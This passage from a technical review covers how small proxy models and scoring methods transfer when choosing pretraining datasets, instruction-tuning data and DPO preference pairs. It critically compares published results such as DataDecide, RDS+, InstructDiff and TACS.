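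Computing influence took about 90 minutes with the full Llama 3.2 3B and about 40 with the ready-made 1B model. IProX took 43 to 51 minutes, including building the proxy. IProX can only shrink a model so far, because quality drops steeply once r falls below about a tenth of its original value, and small errors in each layer may add up in deep networks. It also needs the target's parameters and gradients, so people without access to them can't use it. Each proxy is made for one target, so a team that moves to a new model has to build another proxy and score the data again.

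## Ranking whole datasets with small training runs

Developers also use small models to compare whole datasets. Before a full-scale run, a team usually has several candidate datasets, each with its own sources, filters and rules for removing repeated text. It trains a small proxy model on each candidate and ranks the candidates by the proxies' results. The ranking transfers if the dataset that ranks first at small scale would also rank first at full scale. Khaddaj and colleagues found close agreement between small and large models across ten very different datasets, but a team's candidates are usually more alike.

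Teams tend to shrink the model and the amount of text together, often keeping to 20 tokens per parameter. They also train every proxy with the same hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters) and the batch size (how much text goes into each update). But once the data team has picked a dataset, other engineers tune the full-scale model's hyperparameters to it. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) show in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* that this mismatch can lead a team to choose the wrong dataset.

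### How often small runs pick the better dataset

*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) is the largest public test of the usual practice of ranking datasets with small training runs. The researchers trained models on 25 data recipes at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds. The recipes included C4, Dolma and FineWeb-Edu, along with versions that mixed sources, left some out or applied different quality filters. Each full training run used 100 tokens per parameter. The researchers ranked the recipes by the 1-billion-parameter models' average accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks and tested how well results from the smaller models predicted that ranking.

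Magnusson and colleagues measured success by decision accuracy:

decision accuracy = pairs of recipes where small and large models favour the same one / all pairs

Models with 150 million parameters reached a decision accuracy of about 80% with roughly 2% of the target's training compute. The 25 recipes make 300 pairs, so these models chose the wrong recipe in about 60 of them. Guessing would give 50%. Apart from ties, decision accuracy is Kendall's tau rescaled as (τ + 1) / 2, so 80% corresponds to a tau of 0.6. Decision accuracy counts all errors equally, whether the two recipes differ by a tenth of a point or by five points. The correct choice is also uncertain for some pairs, because accuracy at 1 billion parameters varied between seeds with a standard deviation of up to 2 points for some recipes.

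How well small runs predict the ranking depends heavily on the benchmark. ARC Easy, the simpler half of the ARC science questions, was predictable with a hundred-thousandth of the target's computation, while HellaSwag needed far more. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, no smaller model did much better than guessing. A benchmark is useful for this when the recipes' scores vary widely compared with the noise between runs. *Signal and Noise* (2025) tested this on the same models and found a correlation of 0.79 between a benchmark's signal-to-noise ratio and its decision accuracy.

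Small models also gave better predictions when the researchers scored them by the probability they gave the right answer instead of by accuracy. Using probability, 0.01% of the target's computation was enough for more than 80% decision accuracy on MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and two coding benchmarks, MBPP and HumanEval. Small models' accuracy had been almost useless for predicting results on the coding benchmarks. Predictions for two mathematics benchmarks stayed close to chance unless the researchers scored the large models by probability too. When the small models used more than about a tenth of the target's computation, accuracy tended to predict better than probability.

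A ranking from one small size can't be used to predict a crossover, where one recipe overtakes another as models grow. Scaling laws could in principle predict crossovers, since they fit a curve to each recipe's results at several sizes and extrapolate it. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight versions, and none led to better decisions than a single-size ranking with the same computation. The measured curves often crossed, though real crossovers are hard to tell from noise.

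### Reversals caused by the learning rate

In DataDecide, a formula based on model size set the learning rate, so all 25 recipes had the same rate at a given size, including at 1 billion parameters. The 80% figure therefore describes how well untuned small models predict untuned large ones. Wang and colleagues argue that the right comparison is between the results each recipe gives under its own best settings:

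best recipe = the D with the lowest min over λ of L(D, λ)

Here L(D, λ) is the target model's validation loss (its loss on held-out text) after training on dataset D with hyperparameters λ.

They tested 23 recipes. Ten were mixtures of sources from the Pile, and three were the web datasets C4, RefinedWeb and DCLM-Baseline (DCLM). Six combined low- and high-perplexity text from the RedPajama-V2 web collection in different proportions, and four were versions of DCLM with stricter limits on repetition. The proxies were GPT-2 and OPT models with 125 million parameters and a Pythia model with 70 million. The main targets were GPT-2 Large, with 774 million parameters, and Pythia 1B. For each recipe, the researchers tuned the target's learning rate, batch size and weight decay (a setting that pulls parameters towards zero). The project took more than 20,000 training runs.

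Wang and colleagues compared DCLM with a variant that uses stricter deduplication. DCLM's standard rules drop a document if repeated five-word sequences make up more than 15% of its characters. The variant lowers that limit to 8% and makes similar cuts for sequences of up to ten words. The researchers trained the 125-million-parameter GPT-2 on both datasets at two similar learning rates, each close to the best rate for the model. At the lower rate, DCLM gave a lower validation loss and a higher average score on five benchmarks. At the slightly higher rate, the variant did better on both measures. The researchers think DCLM's looser deduplication favours smaller learning rates. A data team's recommendation would therefore have depended on a learning rate that it had probably copied from earlier work.

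The six RedPajama mixtures show a similar but limited reversal at 1 billion parameters. With a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻³, a mixture with 70% lower-perplexity text looked best. After tuning, the 50% mixture was best, and the 70% mixture's loss was more than 0.05 higher. But every learning rate below 10⁻³ gave the correct ranking of all six, and that range includes common choices for a model of this size.

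### Why the order depends on the learning rate

Wang and colleagues explain the reversals by looking at a single training step. The step changes the parameters from θ to θ − η∇ℓ, where η is the learning rate and ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss on the training data. A Taylor expansion approximates the resulting change in validation loss by a term proportional to η and a term proportional to η²:

ΔL ≈ −η a + ½ η² b

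a = ∇L · ∇ℓ  and  b = ∇ℓᵀ H ∇ℓ

The first-order term depends on the gradient alignment a, which is large and positive when the step that lowers the training loss also lowers the validation loss. In the second-order term, H is the Hessian of the validation loss, so b measures how sharply that loss curves along the step. If the loss curves upwards, a long step can overshoot and lose part of the gain. Doubling the learning rate doubles the first term and quadruples the second.

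Suppose dataset A is better aligned with the validation data than dataset B, but the loss curves more sharply along A's steps. The numbers below are invented for easy arithmetic, and real learning rates are much smaller.

| Dataset | a | b | Change in loss at η = 0.1 | Change in loss at η = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 10 | −0.20 + 0.05 = −0.15 | −0.40 + 0.20 = −0.20 |
| B | 1.5 | 4 | −0.15 + 0.02 = −0.13 | −0.30 + 0.08 = −0.22 |

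A ranks above B at the lower rate and below it at the higher one. The order changes at η = 2(2.0 − 1.5) / (10 − 4), or about 0.17, where the two expressions are equal. Well below that rate, the order depends only on alignment.

The same calculation shows why similar recipes are harder to compare. If A's alignment were 1.6 instead of 2.0, the order would change at about 0.03. Training on random batches adds a noise term, which also grows with η² but shrinks as the batch size increases. Wang and colleagues combine these effects into an upper limit on the learning rate, and the limit falls as the smallest difference in alignment between any two candidates shrinks. Their estimates of the limit, from warm-up runs that took only minutes, were within the range of learning rates at which rankings transferred.

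A single step only crudely approximates a run of thousands, so the researchers also added up the gradient alignment over the first 2,000 steps of real runs. At small learning rates, these totals ranked the 23 recipes almost identically for the 125-million-parameter GPT-2 and GPT-2 Large, with a correlation above 0.98. At higher learning rates, the small model's totals still predicted the tuned large model's ranking with a correlation of about 0.88, while the correlation for the small model's actual loss fell below 0.4. The gradients therefore still contained useful information that the final loss no longer reflected.

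### Training proxies at very small learning rates

The proposed fix is to train the proxies at a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, typically between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶. At standard rates, the proxies' rankings correlated with the tuned GPT-2 Large's ranking at below 0.75. At rates below 10⁻⁴, the correlation rose above 0.92 for proxies from all three families, so the rankings transferred between architectures as well as sizes.

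For the 125-million-parameter GPT-2 and the tuned Pythia 1B, the correlation was above 0.95. Wang and colleagues give the learning rate for this result as 10⁻⁵ in their introduction but as 10⁻⁶ in their chart of the same two models. Both rates are in the recommended range, so the discrepancy matters little in practice. In a separate result, where the rate was clearly 10⁻⁶, the small GPT-2's losses closely tracked its own losses after full tuning.

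Better rankings led to better choices of recipe. The researchers imagined a team that uses proxies to shortlist a few recipes, then tunes the target model on each and keeps the best. With proxies trained at standard learning rates, the team's validation loss could be more than 0.25 higher than with the best recipe. The best and worst RedPajama mixtures differed by less than that, just over 0.2. Very small learning rates consistently brought the team's loss closer to that of the best recipe.

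With small learning rates, the correlation stayed above 0.90 across the batch sizes and weight decays that Wang and colleagues tried. It also stayed above 0.85 when they increased the training text from 20 to 160 tokens per parameter, although this test used only 14 recipes and a 410-million-parameter target. Rankings varied less between seeds, and a 70-million-parameter Pythia ranked the recipes with a correlation above 0.95 after about 3,000 of its 11,000 steps. The method can therefore save computation, but the proxies learn too slowly to be useful models themselves. The learning rate also has a lower limit, because updates below about 10⁻⁷ can be lost to rounding.

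A ranking based mainly on gradient alignment depends heavily on the validation data, since it favours recipes that resemble that data. The main correlations use held-out text from the Pile, and ten of the 23 recipes are Pile mixtures, which probably makes some of the comparisons easy. This overlap can't explain why standard learning rates did so much worse on the same recipes, and very small rates also improved the rankings on nearly all the separate Pile sources and benchmarks. But a team that wants a model for another purpose would need validation data suited to that purpose.

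### What the theory proves

The researchers also prove a version of their claim for random-feature models, which are two-layer networks that train only the second layer and leave the first layer's weights random. If two datasets would lead to different validation losses in an infinitely wide network, training a finite network with a small learning rate puts their expected losses in the same order, provided the network is wide enough and trains for long enough. As width and training time increase, the network's losses after tuning approach those of the infinite network, so small and large models end up with the same ranking.

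The theorem assumes that each input has only one correct output, which isn't true of language, where many words can follow the same text. It also assumes that the training data cover all possible inputs, that an infinitely wide network can fit the data exactly, and that doing so is eventually the best way to lower the validation loss.

The theorem also requires training to bring the network close to its best fit, so the learning rate for a run of T steps must be at least c/T for some constant c. The language-model proxies stop far short of their best fit. Their optimizer, AdamW, moves each parameter by roughly the learning rate at each step, so 11,000 steps at 10⁻⁶ change it by only about 0.01. The evidence for using very small rates on language models therefore comes from the experiments, not the theorem, and none of the experiments had a target model above 1 billion parameters.

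### Larger models and repeated data

Most results with larger targets come from other kinds of test. *DataComp-LM* (2024), the project that produced DCLM, compared datasets at several model sizes up to 7 billion parameters. Results at 7 billion had a Pearson correlation of 0.84 with those at 400 million, 0.96 with those at 1 billion and 0.98 with those at 3 billion. Pearson correlations compare the scores themselves, not just their order. The project also found that gains from better data depended little on the hyperparameters. *OptiSelect* (2026) tested a method that selects data during training. At 124 million parameters, selection did not change the best learning rate for any of seven optimizers.

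These findings suggest that the problem Wang and colleagues describe does not always occur. The two sets of results are compatible if large differences between datasets persist when the settings change, while small ones, such as a stricter limit on repetition, often do not. The Taylor expansion also predicts this pattern.

Other work has looked for better measurements to take from small models. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (Koh, Suk and colleagues, 2025) scores a small proxy model by its loss on worked solutions from stronger models, giving more weight to the parts that matter most for the task. With this score, proxies of up to 1 billion parameters predicted the reasoning performance of models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. The relationship between the proxy's score and the larger model's performance also carried over to new pretraining datasets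 in tests at 1 billion to 7 billion parameters.

In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) returned to the DataDecide models. They measured how often each token of a written solution was among a proxy's five most likely guesses, giving more weight to common tokens. This measure reached a decision accuracy above 85% with about a hundred-thousandth of the target's computation, while benchmark accuracy needed more than a tenth to do as well. The researchers picked this measure as the best of 80, so it may do less well on new datasets. The ranking it predicts also comes from DataDecide's 1-billion-parameter models before any tuning, so predicting it more accurately doesn't show which recipe would produce the best model after tuning. The same limit applies to *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026), which also tries to make such comparisons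 with less computation and predicts a ranking from the same untuned models.

Even careful tuning can't prevent a reversal if larger models really benefit from different data. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) compared unfiltered web text with filtered versions, using models of 15 million to 7 billion parameters. They tuned the number of training steps and the weight decay, and set the learning rate according to model size. In the main comparison, the unfiltered pool held about 670 million tokens. The strictest of five filters kept 2.1% of it, so training repeated that data many times.

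The unfiltered text gave the worst results of the six datasets when training used little computation and the best when it used the most. It overtook all five filtered versions only in models with at least 330 million parameters. The 15-million-parameter model seemed unlikely to do better with the unfiltered text than with four of the filtered versions, however long it was trained. A team using that model as a proxy would have identified the best data for a small model but chosen badly for a large one.

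The amount of training needed before unfiltered text beats filtered text depends on the size of the pool. A 1-billion-parameter model needed about one pass through a 670-million-token pool before unfiltered text beat RefinedWeb's filtering, but about ten passes through a pool of 10 billion tokens. Mohri and colleagues extrapolate that a pool of 240 trillion tokens would require around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs. This extrapolation goes far beyond the pools they tested. They also note that filtering still helps when computation is the limiting factor.

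The best number of repetitions can also change with model size. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026), a 35-million-parameter model had a lower loss after 36 repetitions of a Wikipedia-based dataset than after 24. For an 80-million-parameter model, the loss was 0.139 lower after 24 repetitions than after 36. Wang and colleagues used each text only once in their experiments, so their results don't cover repeated data. A team that plans to repeat its data needs small runs that imitate the repetition, and Wang and colleagues leave the design of those runs to future work.

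## Instruction data chosen by one model family for another

Developers often fine-tune a model on instruction data that somebody else has filtered with a model from another family. In *InstructDiff*, Su, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether data selected this way still helps. They used two Qwen2.5 models and two Llama models to select examples from the same pool, counted how many examples each pair shared, and trained Qwen2.5-7B on each selection. Other groups had more success with similar transfers using different kinds of score, so the outcome depends a lot on what the score measures.

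### A score based on changes in entropy

Entropy measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. If the model gives the tokens in its vocabulary probabilities p, the entropy is −Σ p log p. A model that gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each has an entropy of 0.693. If it gives them 0.9 and 0.1 instead, the entropy is 0.325. InstructDiff averages the entropy over all the tokens of an example's response and measures how it changes after a little training:

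ΔH = H(base model) − H(calibrated model)

Training that moved the model from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.9 and 0.1 would give a ΔH of 0.368. A negative ΔH means that training left the model less certain. The method has four steps:

1. Fine-tune the base model on a random tenth of the pool to get the calibrated model.
2. Run both models on every example and record the change in loss and in entropy.
3. Discard the tenth of the examples at each end of the range of loss changes.
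4. From the rest, keep the examples with the lowest ΔH, usually a tenth of the pool.

The paper describes this as choosing the smallest changes in entropy, but the ranking also depends on whether entropy rises or falls. On mathematics problems, calibration raises the entropy of about half the examples, so the method picks those whose entropy rises most.

The score does not take the target model's task into account. It depends on how one model responds to one short training run, so there is reason to expect different models to give different scores. It also needs a large enough calibration sample. When Qwen2.5-7B was used to select its own training data with 100 calibration examples instead of 1,000, its average mathematics result was 25.03, slightly below the 25.80 for random data.

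### How many examples the models share

The table shows how many examples each pair of models had in common.

| Models A and B | Shared examples | Share of A's picks | Share of B's picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B | 545 | 64% | 62% |
| Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B | 396 | 46% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3 8B | 131 | 15% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B | 164 | 19% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, Llama 3 8B | 152 | 17% | 18% |
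| Qwen2.5-14B, Llama 3.1 8B | 178 | 20% | 17% |

These figures imply that each model picked about 850 to 1,070 examples. The main experiments used pools of 10,000, so unrelated selections of these sizes would overlap by about 9%. If the models had all discarded the same fifth of the pool in the third step, the overlap expected by chance would be about 11%. Qwen and Llama models therefore shared roughly twice as many examples as expected by chance, while the two Qwen models shared about seven times as many.

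The two Qwen models shared 60 to 64% of their picks, and Su, Zhu and colleagues conclude that models of one family share that much. But the two Llama models shared only 37 to 46%, even though they have the same number of parameters and consecutive version numbers. The experiment included only one pair from each family, so it can't show which figure is more typical.

The comparison also lacks a baseline for how much one model's picks change when its calibration sample changes. In *Let the Target Select for Itself*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) measured this for LESS, the gradient-based method, which also begins with a short training run on part of the pool. They changed only the data in that run, six times, and compared the top 500 examples from each. The overlap between pairs of runs ranged from 7% to 67%, with a median of 42%. Rank correlations over the whole pool ranged from 0.10 to 0.84.

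If InstructDiff is equally sensitive, the two Llama models' selections overlapped about as much as one model's selections would if it were calibrated again. The cross-family overlaps of 15 to 20% are well below the median for LESS, which suggests that model family matters, but part of the difference between selections may come from the calibration data.

### What the selected data were worth

Training on the selected data is a more direct test. The next table shows the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on five sets of math problems, ranging up to olympiad level. One row shows the result of training on the full pool, and each of the others uses a selection of about a tenth of it.

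| Source of the training data | Main and small-model experiments | Cross-family experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 25.80 | |
| All 10,000 examples | 27.05 | |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 28.4 | |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.6 | |
| Qwen2.5-7B (the target itself) | 31.63 | 27.93 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | | 30.84 |
| Llama 3 8B | | 26.31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | | 25.74 |

The Llama selections averaged 26.0, only 0.2 points above random selection and a point below training on everything. By this measure, scoring the data with a model from the other family barely helped. Su, Zhu and colleagues report a 19.8% advantage for scoring within the family, but they get that figure by comparing their best same-family result (30.84) with their worst cross-family one (25.74). In the same experiment, the target model's own selections beat the Llama average by 1.9 points, or about 7%.

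The two results for the target's own picks, 27.93 and 31.63, are hard to reconcile because both come from Qwen2.5-7B choosing a tenth of the data for itself. The paper doesn't explain the 3.7-point difference, which is larger than most of the effects under study. The 14-billion-parameter model chose better data than the target did if 27.93 is the right comparison, but slightly worse data if 31.63 is. The random baseline comes from the main experiments, so whatever lowered the target's own result might have lowered a random selection too. The Llama selections would then compare better with random selection. The 14B model's clear lead over both Llama models doesn't depend on the random baseline, although the paper gives no measure of variation between training runs.

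The results with small scoring models have a similar problem. Su, Zhu and colleagues report that the 0.5-billion-parameter model retains 89.8% of the performance of same-size calibration, but random selection retains 81.6% by the same calculation. The 0.5B model keeps 2.6 points of the 5.8-point gain over random selection, or about 45%, and the 1.5B model keeps about 31%. The smaller model does better, so size alone doesn't explain the order. The small model would still be useful to a developer, since it has a fourteenth of the target's parameters and the compute needed for calibration falls roughly in proportion.

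### Choosing data that resemble a task

Targeted selection begins with a few examples of the task that the developer cares about, called the query set, and looks for training data that resemble them. RDS+, which did best in Ivison and colleagues' comparison of selection methods, measures the resemblance with a language model's hidden states. These are the lists of numbers that represent each token inside the model. RDS+ combines the last layer's hidden states h into a single list for the whole example:

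e = Σ wᵢ hᵢ, where wᵢ = i / (1 + 2 + … + L)

Here i is a token's position and L is the length of the text. In a three-token text, the weights are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Later tokens get more weight because the model processes text from left to right, so their hidden states reflect more of the text. RDS+ compares each candidate with each query example by cosine similarity, which is 1 when their lists of numbers point in the same direction. It then cycles through the query examples, adding the most similar remaining candidate for each. This keeps the selected data from covering only the part of the task with the closest matches.

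The advantage of RDS+ grew with the size of the pool. When Ivison and colleagues used it to choose 10,000 examples for each task from a pool of 5.8 million, Llama 2 7B averaged 50.5, compared with 41.1 for a random selection balanced across sources. They also chose a single set of 326,000 examples for all seven tasks. RDS+ then scored 50.9 and balanced random selection scored 47.5. The only other method to beat random selection scored 48.0, and it measured similarity with GTR, a text encoder unrelated to the target model. NV-Embed, an encoder that led a standard ranking of such models, scored 45.3. Choosing examples of middling perplexity scored 41.3, and choosing by the question-and-answer loss ratio scored 35.7.

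Ivison and colleagues then tested whether the scoring model had to match the model being trained. They used each of eight models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families to select data with RDS+ from a pool of 100,000 examples, then trained all eight models on each selection.

| Target model | Score with its own picks | Range with the other seven models' picks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 56.5 | 51.0–53.7 |
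| Llama 2 7B | 45.1 | 42.4–45.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 54.4 | 54.3–57.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | 72.3 | 70.3–72.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.8 | 62.9–70.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.1 | 82.1–83.2 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 57.4 | 56.3–57.6 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 65.1 | 63.4–66.7 |

Target models scored an average of 62.6 with their own picks and 61.9 with another model's. Most of the difference comes from the Qwen target, which scored at least 2.8 points higher with its own picks than with any other model's. Without it, the averages are 63.5 and 63.2. InstructDiff's cross-family test also used a Qwen target, so its poor result may partly reflect something about Qwen models. But the only Qwen model in this table is also the smallest model, so the difference here could be due to its family, its size, or both.

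Two of the target models have 70 billion parameters, far more than the targets in most tests of transfer. For one of them, Llama 3.1 70B, the best and worst selections differed by only 1.1 points. The table shows that the scoring models were nearly interchangeable for most targets. Model family explains little of the remaining variation, since Llama 2 7B made the best selections on average and Llama 2 13B made the worst. Each figure comes from one training run, and the table has no random baseline, so it doesn't show how much the selections helped.

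### Llama's neurons and OLMo's training data

In *Task-Specific Data Selection for Instruction Tuning via Monosemantic Neuronal Activations*, Ma, Shang and colleagues (2025) also found that scores can carry over to another model family. Their method, MoNA, describes each example by the neurons it activates in one layer of Llama 3 8B. A single neuron can respond to unrelated things, such as academic citations and web requests, which makes unrelated examples look alike. MoNA therefore passes the activations through a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts them into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Each nonzero number tends to correspond to a single concept.

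MoNA keeps the 192 largest entries for each token and averages the lists over the example. It compares the result a with the average list b for the query set:

similarity = Σ min(aₖ, bₖ) / Σ max(aₖ, bₖ)

For the lists (2, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1), the smaller values at each position sum to 2 and the larger ones sum to 4, so the similarity is 2/4 = 0.5.

The researchers used these Llama-based scores to choose 5% of OpenHermes-2.5, a set of about a million instructions, and trained OLMo-7B on it. The model averaged 32.42 over five benchmarks, compared with 26.26 for a random 5% and 32.62 for the full dataset. More than half of the gain over random selection came from GSM8K, where accuracy rose from 16.0% to 32.8%. On a second pool of 270,000 examples, training on MoNA's selection gave a score of 34.71, compared with 30.45 for random selection and 33.87 for the full pool.

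These gains are much larger than those from InstructDiff's Llama selections, but they may depend little on Llama's neurons. BM25, which ranks texts by the words they share with the query set and uses no language model, scored 31.99 on the first pool and 33.03 on the second. If matching words produces most of the gain, much of the useful information must be in the text itself, where any competent scoring model could find it. The main results also don't include a selection based on OLMo's own activations, so it's unclear whether those would have worked better than Llama's.

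### Comparing hidden states with gradients

Targeted methods differ both in how they represent examples and in how they choose among them, which makes published results hard to compare. Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) separated these two factors in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*. They used RDS+, GTR and the gradients from LESS to sort a pool of about 198,000 examples into ten bands by distance from the query set. They then trained Llama 2 7B on 500 examples from each band.

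With gradients, the closer bands consistently gave a lower loss on the query set. With hidden states or GTR, distance predicted the loss poorly, and for some tasks the farthest band gave the lowest loss. Gradients also predicted accuracy well on four of the five tasks. But a lower loss didn't always come with higher accuracy. In the closest band, GTR's selections gave higher accuracy than the gradient-based ones on four tasks, despite a much higher loss.

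Nayak and colleagues repeated the experiment with newer models, including Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B and Olmo 3 7B. Gradient distance still predicted loss on the query set, but it predicted accuracy less reliably than before. With a different data pool, hidden states and GTR matched or beat gradients on accuracy. The evidence that gradients work consistently across models is therefore stronger for loss than for accuracy. It also concerns the method rather than the transfer of scores between models, because each model's gradients were tested on that same model.

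When each method selected 10,000 examples, RDS+ and GTR shared more of them with each other than with LESS, the gradient-based method. RDS+ and LESS both used Llama 2 7B in this comparison, while GTR is a different model, so the kind of score affected the selection more than the model that computed it. LESS also favoured shorter examples.

Nayak and colleagues also tested gradient scores from other models for selecting Llama 2 7B's training data. Data selected using SmolLM or SmolLM2, which have 135 million parameters each, matched or beat random selection on all five tasks and sometimes beat data selected using Llama 2's own scores. Data selected using Pythia, which has 160 million parameters, did no better than random selection on several tasks. Data selected using Llama 3.2 3B beat Llama 2's own selections on three of the five. These results, from three training runs each, show that gradient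 scores can remain useful when the scoring model comes from a different family and is about one-fiftieth the size of the target model. They don't show how to tell a good small scoring model from a bad one. SmolLM2 was trained on more than three times as much text as SmolLM, but neither was consistently better for selecting data.

Nayak and colleagues prove a bound that helps explain why the scoring model may matter less than expected. They show that the loss on the test data is at most the sum of several terms. One is the distance between the selected data and the query set, which targeted selection is meant to reduce. Others are the distance between the query set and the test data, the loss on the selected data, and a term that is large when no model can do well on all three sets at once. If the query set represents the task badly, or the pool lacks the necessary skills, a better scoring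 model can't make up for it. The proof assumes a bounded and symmetric loss, unlike the one used to train language models, so the bound shows what can go wrong but doesn't predict performance.

In the experiments, the advantage over random selection also tended to shrink as the number of selected examples grew from 500 to 10,000. A transferred score is therefore less useful to a developer who can train on a large share of the pool.

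### Scores that respond to the format of an answer

Similarity between gradients can reflect an answer's format as well as its content. In *How Output Format Confounds Data Quality and Capability in Instruction Tuning*, Gan, Wei and colleagues (2026) wrote the same answers in four formats, such as plain text and a JSON field, and computed a gradient for each. They subtracted the average of the four from each gradient, leaving the part that varies with format. They then measured how closely this remainder matched that of correct data for the same task, a measure they call residual alignment.

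The paper tested whether residual alignment ranked clean data above data with shuffled answers, mismatched content or a changed format. A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. Residual alignment scored 0.79 on Qwen3.5-4B, 0.58 on Qwen3.5-9B and 0.67 on Mistral-7B. The 9B score falls between 0.35 and 0.65, the range the paper had set in advance as too close to chance to count. The paper counts the three models as three families, although two of them are Qwen3.5 models.

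Most of the separation came from the changed formats. On Qwen3.5-4B, the alignment of a set of examples with its own task averaged 0.978 for clean data and fell to 0.365 when only the format changed. Shuffling the answers made them wrong but lowered the average only to 0.971. Each model's scores also came from its own gradients, so this is weak evidence that quality scores transfer between families.

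The study gives a stronger reason to be cautious when measuring downstream utility. Changing only the required answer format moved an untrained model's accuracy by up to 70 points on the harder ARC science questions. Fine-tuning could raise accuracy by more than 40 points in the format used for training and hardly at all in the others. So selected data can appear to suit a target model because the answers in the data happen to match the benchmark's format.

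### Letting the target choose its own data

Yang and colleagues avoid transferring a ranking. The "target" in their title is the target task, but in their language-model experiments the model that trains on the data also does the scoring. Their method, TACS, fine-tunes the model briefly on the query set instead of on part of the pool, so the composition of the pool can't influence the reference model. It saves the model after the first pass and again at the end, then scores each candidate z by the relative fall in its loss:

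s(z) = (ℓ₁(z) − ℓ_T(z)) / ℓ₁(z)

An example whose loss falls from 2.0 to 1.5 as the model learns the task scores 0.25. The training changes only an adapter, a small add-on to the model, to keep the model from memorising the query set. The researchers set the learning rate and length of training by checking whether training on some query examples helped with others. This is delicate with very few examples, and the query set for TyDiQA, the multilingual question-answering task, had nine.

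They chose data for Llama 3.2 3B from four pools and averaged the results. On TyDiQA, the model scored 60.9 with data chosen by TACS, 59.7 with LESS, 48.1 with random selection and 42.0 before training. On MMLU and BBH, which test knowledge and reasoning, it scored 56.1 and 47.9 with TACS, compared with 56.2 and 48.6 before training. For those tasks, the best choice on average was not to train on these pools.

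For m pools and k tasks, the two methods took the following amounts of computing time on the 3-billion-parameter model:

TACS: 2.64k + 4.21mk GPU-hours

LESS: 46.38m + 0.15mk GPU-hours

With four pools and three tasks, TACS needed about 58 GPU-hours and LESS about 187. LESS spends most of its time computing gradients for the pool, which it can reuse for new tasks, while TACS has to train and score again for each task. With a single pool, LESS takes fewer GPU-hours than TACS once there are seven or more tasks.

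TACS also has to repeat its selection for every new target model. By the same formula, separate selections for three models of this size would take about 175 GPU-hours, almost as much as scoring the pools once with LESS and sharing the result. The tests of InstructDiff and RDS+ suggest that the extra computation may be worthwhile for a developer with a Qwen model. For most of the Llama and OLMo models in the RDS+ test, data selected using the target model was almost no better than data selected using another model.

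## Difficult preference data for models of different sizes

A preference pair can be hard to learn from because the difference between the responses is subtle, the task is demanding or the label is doubtful. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) ranked pairs by difficulty and found that DPO worked better without the hardest ones. Models of different sizes learned the pairs in a similar order, but larger models could use more of the hard ones. A difficulty ranking can therefore transfer between models even when the best cut-off for excluding hard pairs differs.

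### Examples that networks forget

The idea that the same examples are hard for many models appeared earlier in research on image classification. *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues, 2018) counted forgetting events, which occur when a network misclassifies an image that it got right the last time the image came up in training. An image is unforgettable if the network learns it and never gets it wrong again.

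About 31% of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, were unforgettable in all five training runs. Forgetting counts were stable across seeds. Counts from two runs with different seeds had an average Pearson correlation of 0.89, and totals over five runs correlated at 0.98 with totals over another five.

The researchers tested whether the counts carried over to other architectures by comparing a simple network with the much deeper ResNet18, and found reasonably strong agreement about which images were unforgettable. They then used ResNet18's counts to choose data for WideResNet, which takes four times as long to train. WideResNet still performed almost as well as possible without the 30% of images that ResNet18 forgot least. They concluded that forgetting depends more on the images than on quirks of training. But all three networks were convolutional, and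 the WideResNet test only showed that ResNet18's counts could identify images that were safe to drop, not that they ranked the rest correctly.

Toneva and colleagues removed the easiest examples and kept the hardest, whereas Gao and colleagues did the reverse. Toneva's older results already suggested that the hardest examples can be a problem. When the team randomly changed 20% of the labels, the mislabelled images were among the most forgotten. Removing some of the most forgotten images also did less damage than removing moderately forgotten ones. A high score can therefore mark either an instructive example or a faulty one, as with perplexity.

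### Scoring the difficulty of a preference pair

Gao and colleagues measure difficulty with the DPO loss. For a prompt x with preferred response y⁺ and rejected response y⁻, it is:

loss = −log σ(m)

m = β [log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x))]

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives a response, and π₀ is the probability from the frozen copy of the starting model. The margin m measures how much training has raised the preferred response's probability relative to the rejected one's. The constant β scales the margin, and the function σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ) converts m to a number between 0 and 1. Before training, the two models are identical, so m is 0 and the loss is 0.693. A margin of 0.4 gives a loss of 0.513, and a margin of −0.4 gives 0.913.

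The first difficulty measure is the learned step, the earliest training step after which a pair's margin stays above 0.4. The researchers calculate it only for pairs outside the training data, so it doesn't depend on when each pair appeared in training. Calculating it takes a lot of compute because it requires testing every pair after every update.

The second measure, validation loss, is cheaper:

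1. Split the dataset randomly into two halves.
2. Train one model on each half with DPO.
3. Use each model to calculate the DPO loss on the half it did not see.
4. Repeat with two more random splits, and average the three losses for each pair.

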